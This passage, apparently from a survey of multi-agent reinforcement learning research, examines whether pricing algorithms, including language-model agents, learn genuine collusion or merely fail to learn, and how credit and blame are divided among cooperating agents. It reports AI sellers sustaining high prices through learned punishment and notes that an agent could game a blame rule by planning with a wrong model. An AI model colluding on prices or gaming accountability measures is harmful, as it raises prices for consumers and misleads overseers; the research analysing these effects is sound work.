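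These results also bear on Wu's suggestion that ring positions were too rare in training. In the nine-round defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary that attacked rings, many times the share in its regular training. A shortage of examples therefore can't fully explain why the weakness remained, but a lack of variety could, because each round used a single adversary that preferred one kind of ring. To test this, one could train two copies of KataGo on the same number of ring positions, one with many shapes and the other with few, and then train new adversaries against both.

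## Telling collusion from failed learning in pricing algorithms

KataGo lost games because of something it had failed to learn, but a similar failure can raise profits for competing sellers. If two pricing algorithms never learn that undercutting each other would be profitable, both keep charging high prices. Their sales records may look the same as those of two algorithms that have learned to punish price cuts. Economists call high prices collusive only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them, and they disagree about whether the high prices in their simulations meet this definition.

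### Two reasons to keep cooperating

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between collusion and failed learning on a small scale. In each round, a player earns 3 if both cooperate, 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. For sellers, cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting. The game has no fixed end, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

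Suppose the opponent runs either Coop or Grim from the earlier ten-round game. Coop always cooperates, while Grim cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Their behaviour is identical in self-play, where both players cooperate in every round and each now earns 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

A player who defects permanently gets very different results against the two:

- Against Coop, defection earns 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50.
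- Against Grim, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.

Two unconditional cooperators each earn 30 when they could earn 50 by defecting, so they keep cooperating only because neither has learned to do better. Two players who punish betrayal have a good reason to cooperate, since cooperating earns them 30 and defecting would earn them 14. As before, forcing one player to defect once is enough to tell the policies apart.

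Punishment deters only players who care enough about the future. With these payoffs, cooperating with Grim beats permanent defection only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two players who give the future no weight still cooperate, deterrence cannot be the reason, so economists use this case as a control.

A forced defection can be profitable even if cooperation falls afterwards. Suppose two players cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice and defect after any round in which they made different ones. After one forced defection, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector earns 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 over the two rounds, compared with 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 for cooperating, even though the round of mutual defection looks like a punishment. A researcher therefore also has to calculate whether the defection was profitable.

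### Two sellers and a table of values

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1's sales are

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25) + 1]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller.

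*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment, gives the benchmarks. In the competitive outcome, where each seller maximises its own immediate profit given the other's price, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 per period. If they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, each charges about 1.93 and earns 0.338.

The sellers use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values. Each seller can choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs, so each table has 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price p in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the algorithm updates only the entry it has just used:

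Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [profit + 0.95 × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the 15 prices p′ available there. The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much each new result counts.

Each algorithm explores by sometimes choosing a price at random, and otherwise picks the price with the highest value. The probability of a random choice starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. The algorithms do not communicate and start with no information about demand. A session ends once the highest-valued price in every state of both tables has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

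Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller after learning, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. In the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32, or 44% above the competitive level. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

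### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Collusion and failed learning would both produce a high profit gain, so Calvano and colleagues examined the strategies behind it. After learning had finished, they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. That algorithm then returned to its learned policy, while its rival followed its own throughout.

The table traces the average response in sessions where both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78. It uses figures from a 2019 draft by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues.

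| Period | Large cut: seller | Large cut: rival | Small cut: seller | Small cut: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Forced cut | 1.43 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| Next period | about 1.56 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 |
| After 5 to 7 periods, in most cases | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

After the small cut, both sellers drop their prices far below the forced price before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

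The demand formula shows why the cut is unprofitable. At 1.78, each seller earns about 0.32 per period. A seller that undercuts to 1.62 earns about 0.35 for one period, but if both then charge 1.54, each earns only 0.25. The seller therefore gains 0.03 from the cut and loses 0.07 in the first period of low prices alone. In the simulations, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

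The researchers also calculated the best reply to each learned policy, which can be done exactly because freezing the rival's policy leaves the seller with a single-agent problem. In about half the sessions, neither seller could have gained by changing its policy, and on average sellers missed out on only 0.2% of the available profit. By comparison, unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma miss out on 40%. These results are the best evidence against the simplest version of the failed-learning explanation, because a seller that had overlooked an easy chance to undercut would have missed out on much more.

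Two controls removed the conditions that punishment requires. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and their profit gains were small. Sellers with a low discount factor give little weight to future losses, so punishment does little to deter them. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and up to 12% could arise because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options.

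The high prices also depended on the pairing. When the researchers matched algorithms from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, much as agents in laser tag did worse with partners from other training runs. The profit gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The high prices therefore result from the joint policy, and neither seller's policy would produce them with every rival.

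In one variation, a seller entered and left the market at random. The profit gain was still more than half its original level, but the sellers were playing best replies to each other in fewer than 10% of sessions, and forced price cuts in the deviation test were often profitable. Someone who looked only at profits would overestimate how well punishment was sustaining the prices.

### High prices without punishment

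Q-learning updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so it can miss a profitable action indefinitely. For example, two learners in the prisoner's dilemma with no memory and no weight on future rewards each keep just one value for cooperating and one for defecting. Early on, both happen to defect in the same round and learn that defection earns 1. Later, both cooperate and learn that cooperation earns 3. If neither explores further, neither finds out that defecting while the other cooperates would earn 5, so they cooperate forever even though neither can punish the other for defecting.

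In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) call this kind of learning asynchronous. A synchronous learner also works out what its other options would have earned. In the example, it would raise its value for defection towards 5 as soon as the other player cooperated, without defecting itself.

In one market, sellers offered identical products at a cost of 2, the monopoly price was 10, and the algorithms gave no weight to future profits. Synchronous learners quickly reached a price just above 2, while asynchronous learners settled at a much higher one. Both faced the same market and had the same objective, so the difference must come from the learning rule.

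More random exploration can lead a learner in the example to prefer defection. With a learning rate of 0.3, defecting alone raises the learner's value for defection from 1 to 2.2 the first time and to 3.04 the second, which is enough to make defection its preferred action. But Asker and colleagues found that exploration did little to lower prices in their market, even when it lasted twice as long as the original algorithms had taken to settle. Designing the algorithms to account for demand falling as the price rises lowered prices far more.

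Once the sellers remembered the previous prices and valued future profits, as Calvano's do, even synchronous learners charged more than the competitive price, partly because undercutting would have lowered their later profits. But a comparison with sellers that could not respond to past prices indicated that much of the increase was unrelated to punishment. Collusion and failed learning can therefore both raise prices in the same market.

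In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) reach a similar conclusion about algorithms that buy and sell a storable good, using battery operation as the application. The algorithms soon appeared to collude, but imperfect exploration could explain this behaviour without any sophisticated strategy.

Den Boer and colleagues object to the deviation test, arguing that non-collusive policies can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut. They reduced the market to two prices, so that a policy only has to specify a price for each of the four possible pairs of prices in the previous period. This let them work out which combinations of policies amount to reward and punishment. The algorithms often failed to learn such combinations, and a substantial share of the high prices came from other policies.

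The range of events that trigger lower prices supports this objection. The rival's response to a price cut barely depends on the cut's size. Epivent and Lambin report that Calvano's algorithms also lower their prices when a rival raises its price, although a rise takes no customers from them. Any unusual pair of prices may lead the algorithms to use parts of their tables that they have learned poorly, where the chosen prices happen to be low on average. Prices then return to the pair that the algorithms have learned well. Calvano and colleagues' results fit this account, since the learned responses, averaged over sessions, were nearly flat and fairly competitive.

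A response of this kind could still make undercutting unprofitable. But the low prices would be a by-product of incomplete learning rather than something the algorithms learned because it deters undercutting. The deviation test and the best-reply calculation measure how a response affects profits. Finding out why the algorithms learned it requires changing the training.

### The dispute over exploration

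Replying to critics in *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some high prices come from failed learning, which they call spurious collusion. They attribute it mainly to how the algorithms explore. Asker and colleagues had used optimistic initial values, setting every entry in the table far too high at the start. Whenever the algorithm tries a price, it earns less than the entry predicts, so the entry falls and the algorithm moves on to another price, until the values are realistic. It therefore tries many prices, but never at random.

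The reply compares random exploration with optimistic initial values in a market like Asker's, with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Sellers without memory should charge the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. They almost always did with random exploration, but settled on much higher prices with optimistic initial values. Sellers that had memory but gave the future almost no weight showed the same difference. These high prices persisted without punishment. When sellers with random exploration valued the future highly, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished forced price cuts.

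Q-learning can therefore learn to undercut through random exploration when undercutting is the only sensible policy. The sellers with memory are the more convincing control, because they have 3,375 values to learn, while those without memory have only 15. But even with memory, these short-sighted sellers have an easier task than sellers who value the future. They see the full benefit of a price cut at once, while patient sellers also have to learn what will happen over the next several periods. The short-sighted sellers' success therefore doesn't guarantee that patient sellers would also learn successfully.

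The reply also weakens one of the 2020 results. In a robustness test, Calvano and colleagues had set all the initial values high, switched off random exploration, and reported almost perfect collusion. They now attribute high prices to this kind of exploration even where punishment is impossible, so the earlier result needs its own test with forced price cuts before it can count as collusion. The recovery after re-matching raises a similar doubt, because random exploration was off there too and the algorithms tried new prices only when the old ones did worse than expected.

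Calvano and colleagues point out that some textbook punishment strategies also react to any departure from the agreed price, including a price rise. They still find it puzzling that algorithms learn to do this by trial and error.

Further training could separate the two explanations more directly. A researcher could replace one seller with a program that always charges 1.78, then continue training the other seller with the same amount of exploration as before. If that seller learned to undercut, it can find the profit from a price cut, and the original rival's responses had probably kept it from cutting its price. If it stayed at 1.78, it would be failing to learn.

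*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) proposes a related test that retrains one algorithm while holding the other fixed. It also warns against checking only whether an algorithm uses its rival's past prices, because its simulated algorithms learned to punish themselves by responding to their own past prices. A test therefore has to follow both sellers, since the rival would not react to a forced price cut, but the seller that made the cut would keep charging low prices and lose money.

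### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in June 2026, accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that do not matter to the firms. In Calvano's market, a profit 100 periods away counts only 0.6% as much as a profit today, while learning typically takes hundreds of thousands of periods. A firm that actually discounted at this rate would gain almost nothing from prices that rise so late. But the discount factor is a setting of the algorithm, and a firm that changes prices every few minutes may be far more patient than that setting implies. Calvano and colleagues also found that profits began to rise long before learning finished.

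The 2026 version also objects that the sellers all start at the same moment and use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit agreement between the firms, especially since a firm could earn more with the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried. If so, the high prices would result from the choice of software as well as from what the software learned. In a conference abstract, Lambin goes further and argues that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

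Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated financial markets in which traders use reinforcement learning, and found that the traders earned collusive profits without communicating. They traced these profits to two mechanisms and described when each arises. Two markets with equally high profits may therefore need different explanations.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices. These agents reached high prices quickly, without the long trial-and-error training that Q-learning needs, so the objection about timescales is weaker here. Small differences in the wording of their instructions also changed how high prices rose. The researchers examined the agents' text and found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

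Such text suggests a strategy, but the reason an agent writes down may not be what determined its price. If the agent's prompt includes the price history, an experimenter can change one number so that the rival appears to have undercut the agent, then compare the agent's next price with the one it chose from the original history. Repeating this many times would separate a response to the cut from random variation in the model's output. The experimenter could also insert a price rise. If the agent lowered its price after both changes, it would be responding to anything unusual, as Q-learning agents may do.

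### What competition authorities can test

Competition law has mostly dealt with a different question, whether the firms agreed to raise prices. According to *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission argued in a 2024 brief that existing rules cover firms that share a pretrained pricing algorithm or agree on its settings. Contracts and messages could prove such an agreement without any evidence about the learned policies. If the firms never agreed on anything, the learned strategy matters more, but so far mainly economists have proposed tests for it.

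Market data alone are rarely enough to tell collusion from failed learning. Asker and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by up to 38% when stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. Calvano and colleagues note that such studies typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. A station may also cut its prices because its costs fell or demand weakened, so its rivals' reactions to those cuts are not equivalent to their reactions to a forced cut.

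Even if one algorithm is shown to be responsible for the high prices, its rivals may not have learned to collude. *Beyond Human Intervention* describes "adversarial collusion", in which one firm exploits regularities in its competitors' algorithms to raise prices for everyone. Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price might reveal this asymmetry, since only the exploiting firm's policy would need to be designed to keep prices high.

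Calvano and colleagues (2020) suggest that authorities and courts could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. The test would require the algorithm as it was when it set the prices in question, including its learned values and its memory of recent prices. It would also require a realistic model of demand, because a price cut that draws the same response may be unprofitable in one market and profitable in another.

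## Dividing credit and blame within a cooperative team

Each seller in a pricing simulation earns its own profit, so a researcher can at least measure how well each one does. In a fully cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward. If three agents earn 6 points together, the record contains only that total, with no indication of how much each agent contributed.

Suppose agent A holds a door open while agent B or agent C fetches a prize from the room behind it. The team earns 6 if A and at least one of B and C act, and 0 otherwise. In the recorded episode, all three act. One way to score an agent's contribution is to replay the episode without it and measure how much the reward falls. Without A, the reward falls to 0, so A scores 6. Without B, C still fetches the prize, so B scores 0, and C scores 0 for the same reason. But the reward would also fall to 0 if both B and C were removed,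 so their individual scores don't reflect the team's need for at least one of them.

### Averaging over possible teams

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, takes account of what an agent adds to every possible team, including smaller ones. If v(S) is the reward that team S earns and n is the number of agents, agent i's value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

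The sum runs over every team S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of agents in that team. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S join before i if everyone joins in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the agent's average contribution over all orders of joining, which the table lists for the door example.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
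| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Removal and the Shapley value give different scores because B and C are substitutes. Removing B from the full team tests B only when C is there to do the same job. The Shapley value also counts the case where B joins A alone and adds 6. When agents need each other, removal instead gives them too much credit. If fetching the prize took all three agents, removing any one would reduce the reward by 6, so their scores would add up to 18 even though the team earned only 6. The Shapley values would be 2 each.

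Shapley values add up to the full team's reward, provided that an empty team earns nothing. Agents that contribute equally to every team get equal values, and an agent that never adds anything gets zero. But an operator who wants to know whether she can manage without C needs C's removal score of 0, because C's Shapley value of 1 does not mean that removing C would lower the team's reward by 1.

### What replaces an absent agent

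Applying the formula to trained policies requires choosing a substitute for an "absent" agent's actions, because most environments expect an action from every agent at every step. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) tried three substitutes: no action, a random action, and the action of a randomly chosen teammate. They estimated each Shapley value by running pairs of episodes, one with the agent in a random team and one without it, and averaging the difference in reward.

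In one game, three predators chased a faster prey. When all the predators had the same speed, the estimates differed from exact Shapley values by 5% on average. When the researchers gave the predators different speeds, the faster ones had higher values and also caught the prey more often. This agreement is a weak test of the method, because counting catches would also have ranked the faster predators higher. It would be more useful to test whether the method gives credit to a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate but catches nothing itself.

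The evidence from Harvest is better. In this game, six agents collect apples from trees that stop producing if picked bare. One agent's Shapley value was close to zero, and the researchers saw it wandering without collecting anything. When they removed it from the game, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' Shapley values barely changed.

The choice of substitute had a large effect on the scores. In Harvest, scores from idle substitutes and copied actions differed by an average of 73.1 reward units, nearly as much as an equal share of the team's reward, which would be 75 per agent. Scores from random and copied actions differed by an average of 20.5.

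Heuillet and colleagues prefer idle substitutes, which gave the highest scores. Exact Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up entirely of substitutes. The full team's reward doesn't depend on the type of substitute, so the lower scores with randomly moving substitutes mean that these earned more than idle ones, probably by picking some apples. Heuillet and colleagues argue instead that random movement lowers the scores by disrupting the game, for example by stripping trees, but this is doubtful because disruption alone would have raised the scores.

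An idle substitute can also affect the team's performance, for example by blocking a corridor. Its teammates may also play badly because they have never trained with a motionless partner. The score then reflects both the missing agent's work and its teammates' dependence on familiar behaviour.

### Rules for assigning blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines a team's loss as the expected reward of the best joint policy minus that of the team's actual one. To assign blame, it calculates how much the team would gain if a given group of agents switched to its best policies while everyone else stayed the same. This compares agents with ideal behaviour, whereas Heuillet and colleagues compared an agent with an idle, random or copied one.

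They examine five rules for turning these gains into blame:

- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing alone.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have gained.
- **The Shapley value** averages an agent's contribution to the gain over all orders of joining.
- **The Banzhaf index** is similar but gives every group equal weight.
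- **Average participation**, which the researchers propose, splits each group's gain equally among the members who make a difference to some group, then adds up the shares and scales them down.

The table applies these rules to the door example when all three agents stand idle and the team earns 0 instead of the 6 it could have earned. The last two columns describe the rules in general.

| Rule | Blame on A, B, C | Total | Can the total exceed the loss? | Can better play increase an agent's blame? |
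|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No | Not established |
| Shapley value | 4, 1, 1 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Banzhaf index | 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 7.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Average participation | 2, 1.25, 1.25 | 4.5 | No | Only if it changes who makes a difference |

The first two rules assign no blame to any agent, because no agent could have obtained the prize alone. The Banzhaf index assigns blame that adds up to more than the total loss.

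Under the Shapley value, an agent's blame can increase when it plays better. Suppose two robots can lift a heavy box together for 10 points, or the second robot can carry a light box alone for 1. The first robot never turns up. If the second waits by the heavy box, the team earns 0, and the Shapley value assigns 9.5 points of blame to the first robot and 0.5 to the second. If the second robot carries the light box instead, the team earns 1, but each robot is assigned 4.5 points of blame. The second robot adapted sensibly to an unreliable partner, but its blame rises because its new policy would waste a reliable partner's help. Marginal contribution, by contrast, lowers the second robot's blame from 1 to 0.

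Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can distribute the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents that never make a difference, and also guarantee that better play never increases an agent's blame. Average participation does not meet the first requirement, which allows it to meet a weaker version of the last.

Their first experiment has the same structure as the robot example. One agent steers across a grid where some squares carry penalties, and a second agent can override its moves, though each override also carries a penalty. The second agent plans with a model of the first, whose accuracy the researchers varied. The second agent received the least blame when its model was correct under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value. An agent blamed according to the Shapley value could therefore have a reason to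 plan with a wrong model if it wanted to avoid blame.

In the other experiment, four agents kept choosing the wrong one of two levels, and the researchers varied how many had to switch to avoid the loss. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned the full loss to each agent, so the total blame was four times the loss. When at least two had to switch, it assigned no blame to any agent. The agents' Shapley values always added up to exactly the full loss.

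A researcher may have to estimate the agents' policies from recordings. Treating the best estimate as exact typically assigned an agent too much blame. An alternative is to assign each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, following the legal principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to punish one innocent person. This avoided excessive blame but left more of the loss unexplained as uncertainty grew. The cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when uncertainty was slight.

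All these calculations need a model of the environment and the best policy for every group. That is feasible in a small grid, but nobody knows the best joint policy for a game like StarCraft II.

### What caused one result

Shapley values and blame rules describe how policies perform on average, so they can miss what happened in a particular episode. Suppose B fetched the prize while C waited to step in if B failed. B and C have equal Shapley values, although only B acted. Removing B wouldn't reveal its contribution either, because C would have fetched the prize instead.

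Actual causality is the study of which events caused a particular outcome. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others have developed an approach that allows one to hold other facts of the episode fixed while changing the suspected cause. If C stays where it actually stood and B does nothing, the team gets no prize. B's action was therefore a cause, but C's readiness was not.

If B and C both went into the room, neither action was decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a graded measure for such cases. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make its action decisive. A scores 1 because its action is already decisive. B and C each score 1/2 because each becomes decisive once the other drops out. The scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a reward.

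### Effects that pass through a teammate

In a longer episode, an action can also change the result by changing what teammates do afterwards. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, the clinician accepted it, and the patient got worse. A simulation indicates that the patient would have recovered if the AI had suggested treatment E. E may be the better treatment, or it may be so obviously wrong that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen something else that worked.

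To separate these explanations, the researchers compare three versions of the episode:

1. The AI suggests E, and both parties then act as they naturally would.
2. The AI suggests C, as it really did.
3. The AI acts as in version 2, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. If the clinician would have overridden E, they also override C in version 3 and the patient recovers, so the whole improvement came through the clinician. If the clinician would have accepted E, version 3 matches what really happened and the effect is zero, so the improvement came from the treatment.

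An older method, path-specific effects, holds the AI's later suggestions fixed when calculating the clinician's responses, so it can miss part of the influence. Suppose a clinician ignores all suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical condition. In the paper's two-step example, the older method gives an effect of zero, even though the first treatment can change the patient's condition and therefore whether the clinician takes over. Agent-specific effects include this influence because they take the clinician's actions from version 1, where the treatment really changes.

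Data alone usually cannot determine what would have happened to a particular patient with a different treatment. If half of all patients recover with C and half with E, the same patients might recover with either, or E might work only for those who don't recover with C. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume "noise monotonicity", which roughly means that good luck never leads to a worse result than bad luck, whatever the agents do. Under this assumption, the same patients would recover with either treatment. Nobody can check the assumption from records of what happened, but in a computer game, a researcher with the simulator and its random seeds can replay the alternatives directly.

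In simulations of the sepsis problem and a more abstract task, other agents' behaviour often accounted for a large part of an action's effect. The method also gave some indication of how much the simulated clinician trusted the AI, even when the assumption did not hold. A score that ignored the clinician's responses would often have credited or blamed the AI for the clinician's decisions.

### Changing an agent's estimate of its teammate

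Before dividing credit for teamwork, a researcher may want to know whether the agents are working together. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) presents policies that make this easier to test. These concept bottleneck policies first estimate facts that people can understand, such as a teammate's position or the direction it is facing, and then choose an action using only those estimates. During training, the network receives the usual reward signal and a penalty for estimates that differ from the true values in the simulator.

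The researcher can then overwrite one or all of an agent's estimates about its teammate during play. If replacing all of them lowers the team's reward, the agent was using them. The agent was not responding to its teammate through those estimates if the reward stays the same. The same test would suit the hiders in hide-and-seek that seemed to divide the building work.

Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself can reveal a "lazy" agent, one whose actions don't help the team. If the reward does not change after the overwrite, the agent was probably contributing little, like the wandering agent in Harvest.

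In a cooperative cooking game, these tests separated teams that coordinated from teams that acted independently, and both agents in a coordinating pair relied heavily on which way their teammate was facing. In a capture-the-flag game, the tests distinguished two roles within a team. Overwriting one agent's estimates lowered its team's reward only when those estimates concerned its home flag or an opposing attacker, so Grupen identified that agent as a defender. The other agent depended on its estimates of both flags and both opponents, which fits an attacker.

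However, reward may fall for other reasons. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces an estimate with zero, which may disrupt the network only because zero was rare in training. Using a real value from another moment of play would reduce this risk. An agent may also use its teammate's position just to avoid collisions, which is a very limited kind of teamwork.

The test can also miss coordination that agents learned in training and no longer need to adjust. In another experiment in the dissertation, three pursuers that could not see each other chased a faster target, and each learned to approach from its own fixed direction. They divided the work, but had no information about each other for the test to overwrite. With these fixed roles, however, they failed when moving at 80% of the target's speed, while pursuers that could see each other still succeeded at 50%.

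Grupen also looks for connections between agents by comparing the effects of different interventions. In one example, two agents must each choose the correct lever before the first agent can choose between two doors for an extra point. Hiding the lever cue from the second agent lowers the first agent's average score by half a point, because the first agent then reaches the doors only half the time. Hiding the door cue from the first agent lowers its average score by the same amount. A statistical method links the two interventions because their effects are similar. The link reflects a real dependence in this case, but similar effects can also arise by coincidence. These two effects are equal only because there are two doors. With ten, hiding the door cue would lower the average score by 0.9 points. The links are therefore best treated as suggestions for further tests.

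Concept bottleneck policies performed about as well as ordinary ones in Grupen's experiments. The bottleneck must be built in from the start of training, so the method cannot explain an ordinary network that has already been trained.

### Scoring influence without rewards

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) proposes Intended Cooperation Values, which measure how an agent's action changes the other agents' action probabilities. Calculating them requires only the trained policies and the recorded states. For each step, the method applies the agents' actions one at a time in random order. After each action, it recalculates the probabilities for the agents that have not yet acted, and it averages the changes over the episode.

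One version measures how certain the other agents become about what to do. An agent's certainty is the largest possible entropy of its action probabilities minus their actual entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose a teammate has four moves and gives each a probability of 25%, so its certainty is zero. If an action by A opens a path, the teammate may shift to 70% for one move and 10% for each other move. Its certainty rises to about 0.64 bits, and A receives credit for the increase.

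Another version measures consensus, meaning how similar two agents' action probabilities would be if both were in the same position. It is uninformative if all the agents run the same policy and that policy isn't given each agent's index number, because their probabilities would always match.

The researchers checked whether these scores agreed with the agents' learned value functions, which estimate future reward. The two agreed reasonably well in a foraging game where all the agents had to surround an apple and load it together. When an agent moved next to an apple, its teammates became more certain where to go, and their estimated reward rose.

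In a game of tag, the relationship differed between predators and prey. The prey became more certain about what to do when predators came close, presumably because it had to flee, but its estimated reward fell. Predators did better when they kept their options open. In simulated football, the scores did not strictly follow the estimated rewards, and on average neither teammates nor opponents noticeably affected the ball player's certainty.

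A positive score is therefore evidence of influence, but whether the influence helped depends on the game. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the scores may require some knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the foragers must all commit to loading at the same time. The word "intended" in the name is also too strong, because the calculation measures an action's effect on the other policies and would give the same result if the effect were accidental.

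### How well MACIE has been tested

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines several of these ideas in one program. It fits a causal model to recordings, estimates what would have happened if each agent had acted at random, calculates Shapley values, and generates a short explanation in English. A "synergy index" is supposed to show whether the team achieved more than its members would have separately.

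The tests are too weak to show that the scores are right. They cover 90 short episodes of four simple tasks, with two or three agents each. The agents followed greedy policies that Weinberg describes as worse than extensively trained ones, and seven of the ten had negative scores, meaning that random actions would have been better. The closest check on accuracy was a grid task in which the more skilled of two agents scored higher, by 5.33 to 4.87, but guessing would get that order right half the time. Scores also varied little between repeated runs, but that doesn't show they are accurate.

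Some of the reported results are also inconsistent. The discussion section says all the agents in a traffic-light task had positive scores, but the results list three negative ones.

A more basic problem with the synergy index is that its sign reverses when both numbers it compares are negative. These numbers are the team's outcome and the sum of the outcomes with only one agent active. The index subtracts the sum from the team's outcome and divides by the larger of the two. In a navigation task, the average outcome was −73.4 and the index was 0.46, which Weinberg interprets as the clearest case of collective intelligence. By the published formula, these figures imply that the separate outcomes added up to about −50, so the team did worse than their sum. The other task with a positive index also had a negative average outcome.

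The claim that MACIE is 50 to 100 times faster than existing methods is also weak, because the running times for those methods are estimates from other publications. A better test would use trained agents in a game built like the door example, where the researcher knows each agent's Shapley value in advance.

### Choosing a baseline and a norm

Every method in this section is open to the objection that researchers decide who was responsible when they choose a method. Even when the calculations are correct, a score depends on a baseline, the behaviour the method compares an agent with, and often on a norm, a standard for what the agent should have done. In the door example, agent A deserves all the credit if we ask what the team would lose without it. If all three agents stand idle and we ask what each could have gained alone, A deserves no blame.

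The choice of baseline need not be arbitrary, because it can follow from a practical decision. Someone who wants to run a team with fewer robots should compare the team's performance with and without each robot. Someone deciding which policy to retrain should compare each policy with the best one that training could realistically produce. Once the baseline is fixed, an experiment can show that a score is wrong. For example, Heuillet and colleagues' finding about the sixth agent in Harvest would have been wrong if the reward had fallen when they removed it.

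A researcher can also repeat the calculation with several baselines and report what stays the same. In Heuillet and colleagues' experiments, the agents compared with one another similarly under all three baselines, but their estimated contributions differed greatly in size. The comparison between agents is therefore more trustworthy than the number of points attributed to any one of them.

These replies work less well when blame has consequences. If a hospital and the supplier of its AI system dispute who is to blame for a patient's death, each can choose a baseline that favours itself. Agreeing on the baseline before anything goes wrong would prevent this, though it would not make the baseline correct. Identifying which agent caused a failure in a team of language models also involves choosing a baseline.

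Blame also depends on norms, which a better simulation cannot supply. Suppose the two robots had agreed to meet at the heavy box, and the first broke the agreement. If the second waited as promised, most people would blame only the first. If the second gave up and carried the light box, it also departed from the agreement, but the team earned an extra point. Comparing results across baselines won't settle whether keeping the agreement matters more than that point. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic acknowledge that they judge agents by results, and that one could instead judge agents by whether they followed a set of rules. They also warn that no ranking of the desirable properties suits every case.

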